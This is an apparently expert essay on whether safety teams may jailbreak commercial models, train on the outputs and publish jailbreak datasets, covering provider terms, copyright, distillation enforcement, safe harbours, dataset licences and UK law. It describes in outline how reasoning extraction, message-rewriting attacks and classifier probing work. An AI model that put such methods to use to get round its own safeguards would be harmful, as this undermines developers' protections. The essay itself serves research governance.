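OpenAI and Anthropic both give their customers whatever rights they have in the outputs. OpenAI doesn't make this transfer conditional on compliance with its terms, but Anthropic's is "Subject to Customer's compliance with these Terms". A customer who jailbreaks Claude without permission hasn't complied. But in the same clause Anthropic agrees that the customer owns the outputs, and it disclaims any rights it receives to them. It is unclear which part would prevail for a jailbroken answer.

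Whether a provider's terms transfer ownership of outputs matters less if the outputs have no copyright to transfer. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) argues that training on another model's outputs doesn't infringe copyright under traditional doctrine, because copyright protects human authorship. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court has since declined to hear the case. Karim adds that distillation copies a model's behaviour, and copyright doesn't protect ideas, systems or methods.

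The point about behaviour applies better to training than to publishing. Someone who releases 10,000 jailbroken answers is copying text word for word, so they have to rely on the point about authorship. That still leaves some doubt, because the claimant in *Thaler* named a machine as the sole author, and the court didn't decide how much human input would be enough. The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that prompts alone usually don't give a person enough control over the output to count as its author. An attack prompt that a researcher wrote by hand could still have its own copyright.

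The publisher of a dataset can license the parts that people wrote and any creative selection and arrangement of the examples, but may hold no copyright in the model's answers. A condition such as "research use only" would then work mainly as a contract with whoever accepts it.

A customer who jailbreaks a model can also lose some legal protection. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers if someone claims that an output infringes their intellectual property, but only for authorised use. If a jailbroken model reproduces a page of a novel and the team publishes it, the team has to handle any infringement claim without Anthropic's help.

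### Whom the contract binds

Even without copyright, a company can rely on its contract with the account holder. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a licence on a database of telephone listings although copyright didn't protect the listings. Defenders of restrictions on AI outputs can cite the case to argue that customers should keep a promise they made in return for access.

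A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who downloads a public dataset of jailbroken answers hasn't promised the source model's developer anything. Even having an OpenAI account may make no difference, because OpenAI's business agreement defines "Output" as responses to input from the customer and its users, and excludes responses generated for others. Anthropic's Usage Policy uses "outputs" more loosely, so a downloader with a Claude account can be less sure that the policy's restrictions don't apply.

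Someone who publishes the dataset is at more risk than someone who only downloads it. Anthropic forbids customers from supporting a third party's attempt to train a competing model, and releasing the data publicly might count as support. A company that paid a contractor to jailbreak Claude and then downloaded the published data would struggle to claim that it had no part in the breach.

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley made the best-known case against these restrictions in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They argue that copyright largely doesn't cover model weights and outputs, so the companies may have nothing to license. Claims for breach of contract may also fail, because US federal copyright law can override state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In 2022, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a contract claim by the lyrics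 site Genius against Google on that ground. Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against competition to be harder to enforce than clauses against harmful use. They also note that, at the time, no developer had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or a court order enforcing such terms.

They accept that weaker terms would leave developers with fewer ways to prevent misuse, but think that legislation should distinguish good uses from bad ones. Anthropic gives two reasons for restricting uses by contract: models trained on Claude's outputs may lack Claude's safeguards, and customers shouldn't use Anthropic's investment to build direct competitors.

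For safety data, those reasons lead to different conclusions. A guard model that only labels text can't give anyone bomb-making instructions, so it hardly matters that it lacks Claude's safeguards. The harmful answers it was trained on are more of a concern, since someone else could use them to train a chatbot to give similar answers. A rule that allowed the guard model but controlled the raw data would address the safety concern better than a ban on all training.

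The courts may take a long time to settle any of this, partly because both companies send most disputes to private arbitration. A small laboratory's financial risk depends on which company's terms it breaches. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees paid over 12 months, so if the laboratory had spent $800 on Claude in the past year, Anthropic could recover at most $800 for the breach itself. The cap doesn't apply if the laboratory has to defend Anthropic against someone else's claim, and Anthropic could still seek a court order.

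OpenAI has broader remedies under its May 2025 agreement. It can claim lost profits from a customer who bypasses safeguards or trains a competing model, and the cap on damages doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, which could include a deliberate jailbreak. Still, either company is much more likely to close a customer's account than to claim damages.

### Enforcement in 2026

The companies have concentrated on competitors who collect outputs on a huge scale. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the laboratories were trying to copy skills such as coding, reasoning and using software tools, rather than collect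 harmful text.

Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed more than 151 million requests over three months to Alibaba alone.

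Not everyone sees distillation mainly as theft. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most of it as fairly benign processing, in which developers use a model to refine data they already have, but also says that distilling a skill from a leading model can help a laboratory catch up much faster. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models.

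Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. In a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic gives the reduction in terms of reasoning tokens, so the figure doesn't show that people now collect 90% fewer ordinary answers, jailbroken or otherwise.

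Reasoning is valuable to competitors. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, says that in Anthropic's tests a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. Anthropic now uses classifiers to block attempts to extract reasoning, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier thoughts into another language. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began.

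OpenAI has similarly made its models' protected reasoning harder to extract. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that extraction attempts in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that users need the reasoning to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. The restrictions also make closed models a very poor source of unsafe reasoning for training guard models, so open reasoning models are now the practical choice.

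### When safety research looks like distillation

Anthropic looks for very large volumes of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive wording, and content that would be useful for training a model. A team collecting jailbroken answers would probably send requests that fit all three patterns.

If a team used Claude to generate as many harmful requests as HarmAug did, it would send nearly the same instruction at least 100,000 times, which is about two-thirds of the traffic Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. Splitting the work among several students' accounts would look more suspicious if they shared a payment card, because Anthropic treats shared payment methods and coordinated timing as signs of a campaign.

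Even collecting safe answers could raise suspicion. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored subjects. A team that asks Claude for polite refusals to thousands of harmful requests is doing something very similar, and the traffic alone doesn't show that its purpose is different. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, as researchers do when they use a model as a judge.

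The new classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to the Chinese report, but the rate may be much higher for a team that sends strange prompts on purpose. Since late September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by its most accurate safeguards. On its newest models, recently created API accounts can't edit earlier messages in a conversation, which could disable attacks that rely on rewriting them.

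In late November, an anonymous poster on the forum Hacker News complained that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster wrote that the company trained no models and that its automated tests might have triggered the accusation. Several readers suspected a stolen API key instead. The post is the only evidence for the story. Cornelißen notes that the poster never published Anthropic's message and that Anthropic had not commented publicly two days later.

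Automated tests and distillation look alike because both involve many similar requests and systematic storage of the answers. Cornelißen recommends using separate API keys for different purposes and recording what each one is for. A safety team would do well to contact the model's provider before collecting anything, because if the jailbreak is unauthorised, good records will only prove that the team breached the terms.

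### Research safe harbours

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that terms of service discourage honest safety testing. Researchers who find a flaw may lose their accounts or face legal action, so some avoid the work or don't publish it. The paper asks companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for instance by letting universities or other trusted bodies vet the researchers.

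*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standardised reports of AI flaws, broad disclosure programmes, and a way to send one report to every developer whose model may share the flaw.

Companies have granted part of the general protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but each company chooses whom or what to allow. Anthropic can authorise jailbreaking, as it did for the bug bounty on its classifiers, and people in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards through its verification programmes. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists a policy on research access and another that defines good faith in finding and reporting vulnerabilities. Google exempts its own testing programmes.

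The companies have good reason to be selective. Anthropic found that people most often set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes, and it has tightened its checks on all three. A competitor could pose as a safety laboratory to get broad access. University vetting would make that harder but would exclude independent researchers.

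A safe harbour for testing also wouldn't settle whether researchers may train on the outputs. Reporting a flaw takes only a handful of outputs as evidence, whereas a researcher building a corpus wants to keep thousands and train on them. A team should therefore ask in a single request for permission to jailbreak the model, store the outputs, train a specified kind of model on them and publish the data. Even full permission from the company doesn't override criminal law on possessing certain content.

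### From GPT-4 to a commercial guard model

If a company wants to sell a small guard model like HarmAug's, the first licences and terms to consider are those of the models used to make WildGuardMix, which include OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers who used OpenAI's service had to follow its terms.

The Allen Institute for AI published WildGuardMix under ODC-BY, a database licence that allows commercial use as long as users credit the source. The licence covers rights in the collection but not any separate rights in each text, and it can't give users permission on behalf of OpenAI or Meta.

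Lee and colleagues combined WildGuardMix with text and labels from Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama-Guard-3. The resulting dataset therefore involves Google's Gemma terms and three versions of Meta's licence, in addition to the terms and licences already involved in WildGuardMix.

If the company only downloads the finished data, it has a good argument that it never agreed to most of these terms. That argument is weaker if it repeats any of the steps to extend the data, because it then accepts the licence of each model it runs. Labelling new examples with Llama-Guard-3 would require it to sell its product under a name that starts with "Llama". If it generated new refusals with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the old ban on improving other large language models would become relevant. That ban may not cover a text classifier with 435 million parameters, but it would cover a seven-billion-parameter Mistral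 model. Gemma's rule on derivatives is less of a problem, since a classifier that only labels text doesn't perform similarly to Gemma, but the ban on circumventing Gemma's safety filters would still apply.

The company could avoid some of these conditions by switching to a source model such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has an Apache 2.0 licence. In the HarmAug tests, a classifier trained on Mistral's requests performed only slightly worse than one trained on Gemma's. The company would still need another source for the answers and labels.

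## Releasing the data

A team with all the permissions it needs to publish a corpus still has to decide whether publishing would do more good than harm. Harmful answers that can help a university train a guard model can also help someone else remove a chatbot's refusals.

### The case for publishing

Supporters of release want other researchers to be able to repeat and check safety experiments. Researchers can't do that if a developer shares a model's weights but not the data used to train it to refuse. *WildTeaming at Scale* presents its open dataset as a step towards more transparent safety training.

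Rao and colleagues compared 11 moderation tools, including their own. Nine had public weights, but only three had public training data. The two without public weights were commercial services, which cost money and can change without notice, so researchers may be unable to repeat earlier experiments.

People who adapt open models need safety data too. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 on maths problems, and the model's rate of harmful answers to WildJailbreak requests rose from 10.5% to 22.9%, although the new data was harmless. A common remedy is to mix the model's original safety data into the fine-tuning, but developers rarely disclose that data. Of the four models in the study, only OLMo2 had public training data. Mixing in its original safety data reduced its average rate of harmful answers from 0.95% to 0.60%.

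Open data also helps teams that can't afford to collect their own. Lee and colleagues started from WildGuardMix to train a small guard model, then released the model, their synthetic data and their code so that others could extend the work.

The best evidence for releasing the data comes from outside checks on labels. Because WildGuardMix is public, Feng and colleagues could trace the WildGuard model's trouble with opening refusals to a gap in the labels. With only the guard model, they would have had to guess the cause. Anyone building a similar corpus can now avoid the same gap.

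### Dangerous answers and attack prompts

A published corpus can be more useful to a criminal than the jailbroken model that produced it, because the team has already discarded the refusals and sorted the rest by subject. If the team has also checked the answers for accuracy, it has removed many of the errors that would have hindered a criminal.

Attack prompts carry a different risk, because people can reuse them on other models and for other requests. The attacks in *WildTeaming at Scale* aren't tailored to one model, and needed an average of 2.4 attempts to succeed against Mistral-7B and 8.6 against GPT-4. Scale AI's set of human jailbreaks, released in 2024, contains 2,912 prompts from 537 conversations. Multi-turn data like this is scarce, which makes it valuable to defenders but also gives attackers a reason to study it.

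Withholding attack prompts does little good if the team publishes the code that generates them. The code for *WildTeaming at Scale* is public, so anyone with access to a suitable model can produce new attacks. A team worried about misuse of its attack prompts should consider the code, the paper's appendix and the dataset together.

### Personal data

WildGuardMix's training set includes 1,888 requests from public logs of real conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, employers and relatives, and removing names from the logs doesn't always make them anonymous. For example, a message about a dispute at a small town's only pharmacy could identify its author to the town's residents.

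Rao and colleagues' classifier performed worse when they left such requests out of its training set, even though the requests made up only about 2% of it.

*WildTeaming at Scale* offers a partial solution. It used GPT-4 to analyze about 17,000 real attack prompts, separating each request from the tactics used to disguise it and defining each new tactic. Other models then applied those tactics to machine-written requests. The resulting prompts reflect how real people attack chatbots without needing to repeat what those people wrote. Teams using this method should still check that no distinctive phrases from the original prompts remain.

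The source model can introduce personal data of its own. It may reproduce a real address from its training data or generate a false claim that a named person committed a crime. Such a claim can damage the person's reputation if it appears in a public file without its context.

### Removing another model's refusals

Fang and colleagues found that adding BeaverTails, a public set of questions with safe and harmful answers, to ordinary fine-tuning data made three of four models answer harmful requests more often.

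They included BeaverTails as a possible way to preserve safety, so a careless user could do the same damage by accident. Another public dataset, Aegis, made three of the four models safer. A publisher can reduce the risk of accidents by clearly marking which answers a model should imitate and which it should avoid.

Clear labels won't stop someone who wants to remove a model's refusals. But that person can already use other public datasets, and needs only about 100 harmful examples, according to work cited by Huang and colleagues. They can also download an uncensored model without training anything. So one more collection of ordinary harmful answers adds little. A collection on a subject that existing sets barely cover could add much more, especially if it came from a stronger model than the ones people can download.

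### Spread into other datasets and benchmarks

Safety datasets are often built from earlier ones. For WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues took 9,491 prompts from existing collections, including the attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote in 2022. Lee and colleagues then trained on WildGuardMix for HarmAug. An error in one of those attacks could therefore have carried over into both projects, and someone using HarmAug might not know that some of its training data came from the 2022 dataset.

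The same sources are also used in tests. Fang and colleagues measured safety with requests from four datasets, including WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, and used the WildGuard model as the judge. This is reasonable for comparing training methods. But if a developer had trained a model on those datasets, it could score well partly because its training included similar requests, and the judge might share some of its blind spots. Young suspected that this kind of familiarity had inflated some guard models' scores on public prompts.

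A publisher can keep part of the corpus private for testing. The publisher can also put a unique string of characters in each public file so that developers can find the data and exclude it from general training, but this works only if people who copy the data also copy the string.

### How much risk one row adds

The harm a row could do depends on how much it adds to what someone can already do with a search engine and a downloadable model. A fraudulent bank email adds almost nothing, since examples are easy to find and many open models can write another. A correct solution to a difficult step in making a biological weapon could add a great deal, even if every other step is already public.

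Mistakes matter more in instructions for a weapon than in a scam email, because one wrong quantity can ruin a laboratory procedure, while a scam can succeed despite a clumsy sentence. Jailbroken answers often contain mistakes, which lowers the risk of releasing them. However, Zhu and colleagues found that the strongest Claude models lost much less accuracy when jailbroken than weaker ones did, so answers from a current frontier model may be more dangerous to release than those from a small, older one.

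Fixing the source model reduces the risk from attack prompts. If the developer has blocked an attack and it no longer works on comparable models, publishing it mainly helps researchers. A team can report an attack to the developer and allow time for a response before publishing it. This doesn't work as well for open models, since a developer can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. A fix also doesn't make harmful answers safer once someone has saved them.

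To estimate the added risk, a team could give a specialist the seed request, a search engine and an hour, then compare what the specialist finds with the jailbroken answer. A small sample would be enough for ordinary fraud. For weapons, the team should involve people who already handle such information, because the comparison could produce better instructions than either source.

The results may justify withholding only part of the corpus. Suppose 400 of 10,000 answers concern biological and chemical weapons, and the rest concern scams, insults and common crimes. Withholding the 400 would remove most of the danger but only 4% of the answers. But those answers are probably the hardest for another team to replace, and a guard model trained on the public version could be weakest on the most serious harms.

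### What existing releases contain

Public safety datasets expose very different material, even when their descriptions sound alike.

| Dataset | Harmful requests | Answers to them | Material from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 50,050 direct and 82,728 disguised | Refusals | Tactics, applied to machine-written requests |
| WildGuardMix (training set) | Direct and disguised, including 15,778 machine-written attack prompts | Refusals and more than 10,000 answers that comply | 1,888 requests from chat logs |
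| HarmAug | 100,000 attempts at new harmful requests | A refusal and an attempted harmful answer for each | None in the new requests, though real examples may have guided them |
| BeaverTails | Direct questions | Safe and harmful answers | Some questions written by people |

WildJailbreak contains by far the most attack prompts but pairs them with refusals. A reader could learn a lot about disguising requests from its prompts but would find few dangerous instructions in its answers. HarmAug pairs plain requests with harmful answers. Those answers came from an old Llama 2 model, so few of them are likely to contain knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

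WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix both have an ODC-BY licence. Both are also gated, so people must give their details and accept the Allen Institute's guidelines before downloading. BeaverTails has a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Neither licence does much to prevent misuse, since someone planning a crime is unlikely to be deterred by a copyright condition. Collecting people's details is more useful, because it gives the publisher a list of people to contact if something goes wrong.

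### Why a recall is difficult

A dataset derived from WildJailbreak shows the limits of such a list. Its Hugging Face page has a blank description and gives no source, licence or contact, although WildJailbreak's licence, ODC-BY, requires credit. Visitors can read a sample of the rows on the page, so material from a gated dataset is now available without the access controls.

Each row contains a request, a label and a language model's reasoning about whether the request is harmful. The reasoning often restates the request in different words. If the Allen Institute found a real person's medical details in one of its prompts and deleted them, a search of the derived version for the exact text might find the copied prompt but miss the paraphrase. The institute could email everyone who had filled in its form, but people who had downloaded only that version wouldn't be on the list.

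That version had only about ten downloads in the month before the page was saved, so its reach is small. But a popular dataset can have many such derived versions, and a model trained on any of them may retain what it learned after the files are deleted. Version numbers and a public list of deleted rows help users who want to cooperate. A publisher should still treat release as permanent and check the data carefully beforehand.

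### Releasing part of the data

Teams can publish less than the full corpus, but each restriction rules out some research.

Publishing the requests without the answers removes the dangerous instructions and still lets others train guard models that screen users' messages. More than half of the rows in WildGuardMix's training set (48,783 of 86,759) have no answer. But researchers couldn't use the requests alone to train a guard model that screens answers, build preference pairs or check whether the judge labelled the answers correctly. They could generate new answers with their own model, but would have to label them.

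Replacing the harmful answers with refusals, as in WildJailbreak, keeps the data useful for training assistants. It has the same drawback for guard models that screen answers, and it leaves any attack prompts in the released data.

A team can also publish only labels and embeddings. Others could then measure how varied the corpus is, group similar examples and train a simple classifier on the embeddings. They couldn't read a disputed example to decide whether its label is right, or fine-tune a language model on the text. Publishing embeddings still carries some risk, since software can sometimes reconstruct much of a text from its embedding.

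Publishing only the trained classifier gives small companies a working filter, which many of them need. Outsiders can test it for errors but can't trace an error to the data, retrain it under a different policy or find out whether their test prompts were in its training set. A public classifier can also help attackers. Automated red teaming with HarmAug's small guard model took half as long and still found attack prompts effectively. An attacker could use a public classifier in the same way to look for prompts that it fails to flag.

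Another option is to publish instructions for generating safety data instead of the data itself, as suggested by the method of Fang and colleagues. They have a model write safety-related requests and answer them, use a guard model to find unsafe answers, and replace those with safe ones. They then mix the result into later fine-tuning. With this data, Llama 3 gave harmful answers 0.58% of the time on average, compared with 6.28% after fine-tuning without it. OLMo2 gave harmful answers 0.50% of the time with data it had generated itself and 0.60% with its original safety data.

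This could replace the release of safety data for someone who only wants to preserve a model's existing refusals. It works less well when the model has few refusals to preserve. Mistral still gave harmful answers 13.7% of the time, compared with 45.5% without the extra data. The approach also gives every team a different dataset, so nobody can check another team's labels or be sure that two results differ because of the training method.

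Vetted access allows the most research of any partial option, because approved users can see everything. The publisher checks who they are and may have them sign an agreement or work on its computers. This level of access suits the 400 weapons answers in the invented example. But vetting takes staff time, excludes many independent researchers and students, and slows down reviewers who want to check a surprising result. If approved users can download the files, one careless person can still leak them. Keeping the files on the publisher's computers reduces that risk but may rule out large training runs.

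For many teams, a mixture would be better than any single option. They could publish the requests, contrastive benign prompts and trained classifier openly, offer most of the harmful answers through gated access, and restrict the small number that would give real technical help.

### Content that is illegal to hold

Access controls and vetting agreements don't help with material that the team can't legally possess. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. In the UK, creating, possessing or distributing such images is illegal even if they are AI-generated (government factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act, May 2026).

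Possessing text can also be illegal. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, it is an offence to possess any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. A jailbroken chatbot's answer could meet that description, and an automated pipeline might save it before anyone had read it. It is a defence to prove a legitimate reason for possessing the item, but a team would have to persuade a court that training a classifier was such a reason.

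The law on images created a similar problem for people who test AI systems. The Internet Watch Foundation (2025), a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, explained that testers could commit an offence by inadvertently creating criminal images while checking whether a model would produce them. The charity's reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same period of 2025.

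The UK government responded in November 2025 with a plan for authorised testing. Under the plan, announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities as testers. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson extended the plan to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent in a letter introducing the amendments.

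Parliament included the plan in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, as Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) notes. The two sections on testing came into force on 29 June. They allow the Secretary of State to make regulations that create a defence for authorised people, but don't themselves authorise anyone to carry out testing. Hanson told the House of Lords that Parliament would have to approve those regulations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

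The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, make it a crime to break them, provide for the authorisation to be suspended or withdrawn, and impose fees. A laboratory has no protection under these sections, and must rely on any existing defences to the older offences, until regulations are in force and the Secretary of State has authorised it.

Even an authorised laboratory may not be able to build a corpus. The defence can cover the offence of possessing written guidance, so it could protect someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to find out whether it will write such guidance. But the activity must be part of, or connected with, testing whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to create it. Keeping the answers to train a guard model serves a different purpose. The regulations or the terms of an authorisation might allow some of this, but I doubt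 they would allow the corpus to be released for public download.

Other parts of the Act could affect attack prompts. One section makes it an offence to make, possess or supply something designed to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Its definition includes "information in electronic form", so it might cover a prompt written to make an image model produce such images. According to the factsheet, the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and won't criminalise AI developers. Another section extends the ban on written guidance to advice about creating such images. Neither section was in force in late August 2026.

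A team without authorisation should leave this subject out of its seed requests and screen outputs automatically before storing them. If illegal material still gets through, the team should stop and take legal advice before copying it or sending it to anyone, including colleagues who might help to label it. Excluding the subject will leave the guard model with a gap in one of the areas where detection matters most. An organisation that can lawfully hold the material may be able to test the model and return only the scores, so that the team learns how large the gap is.
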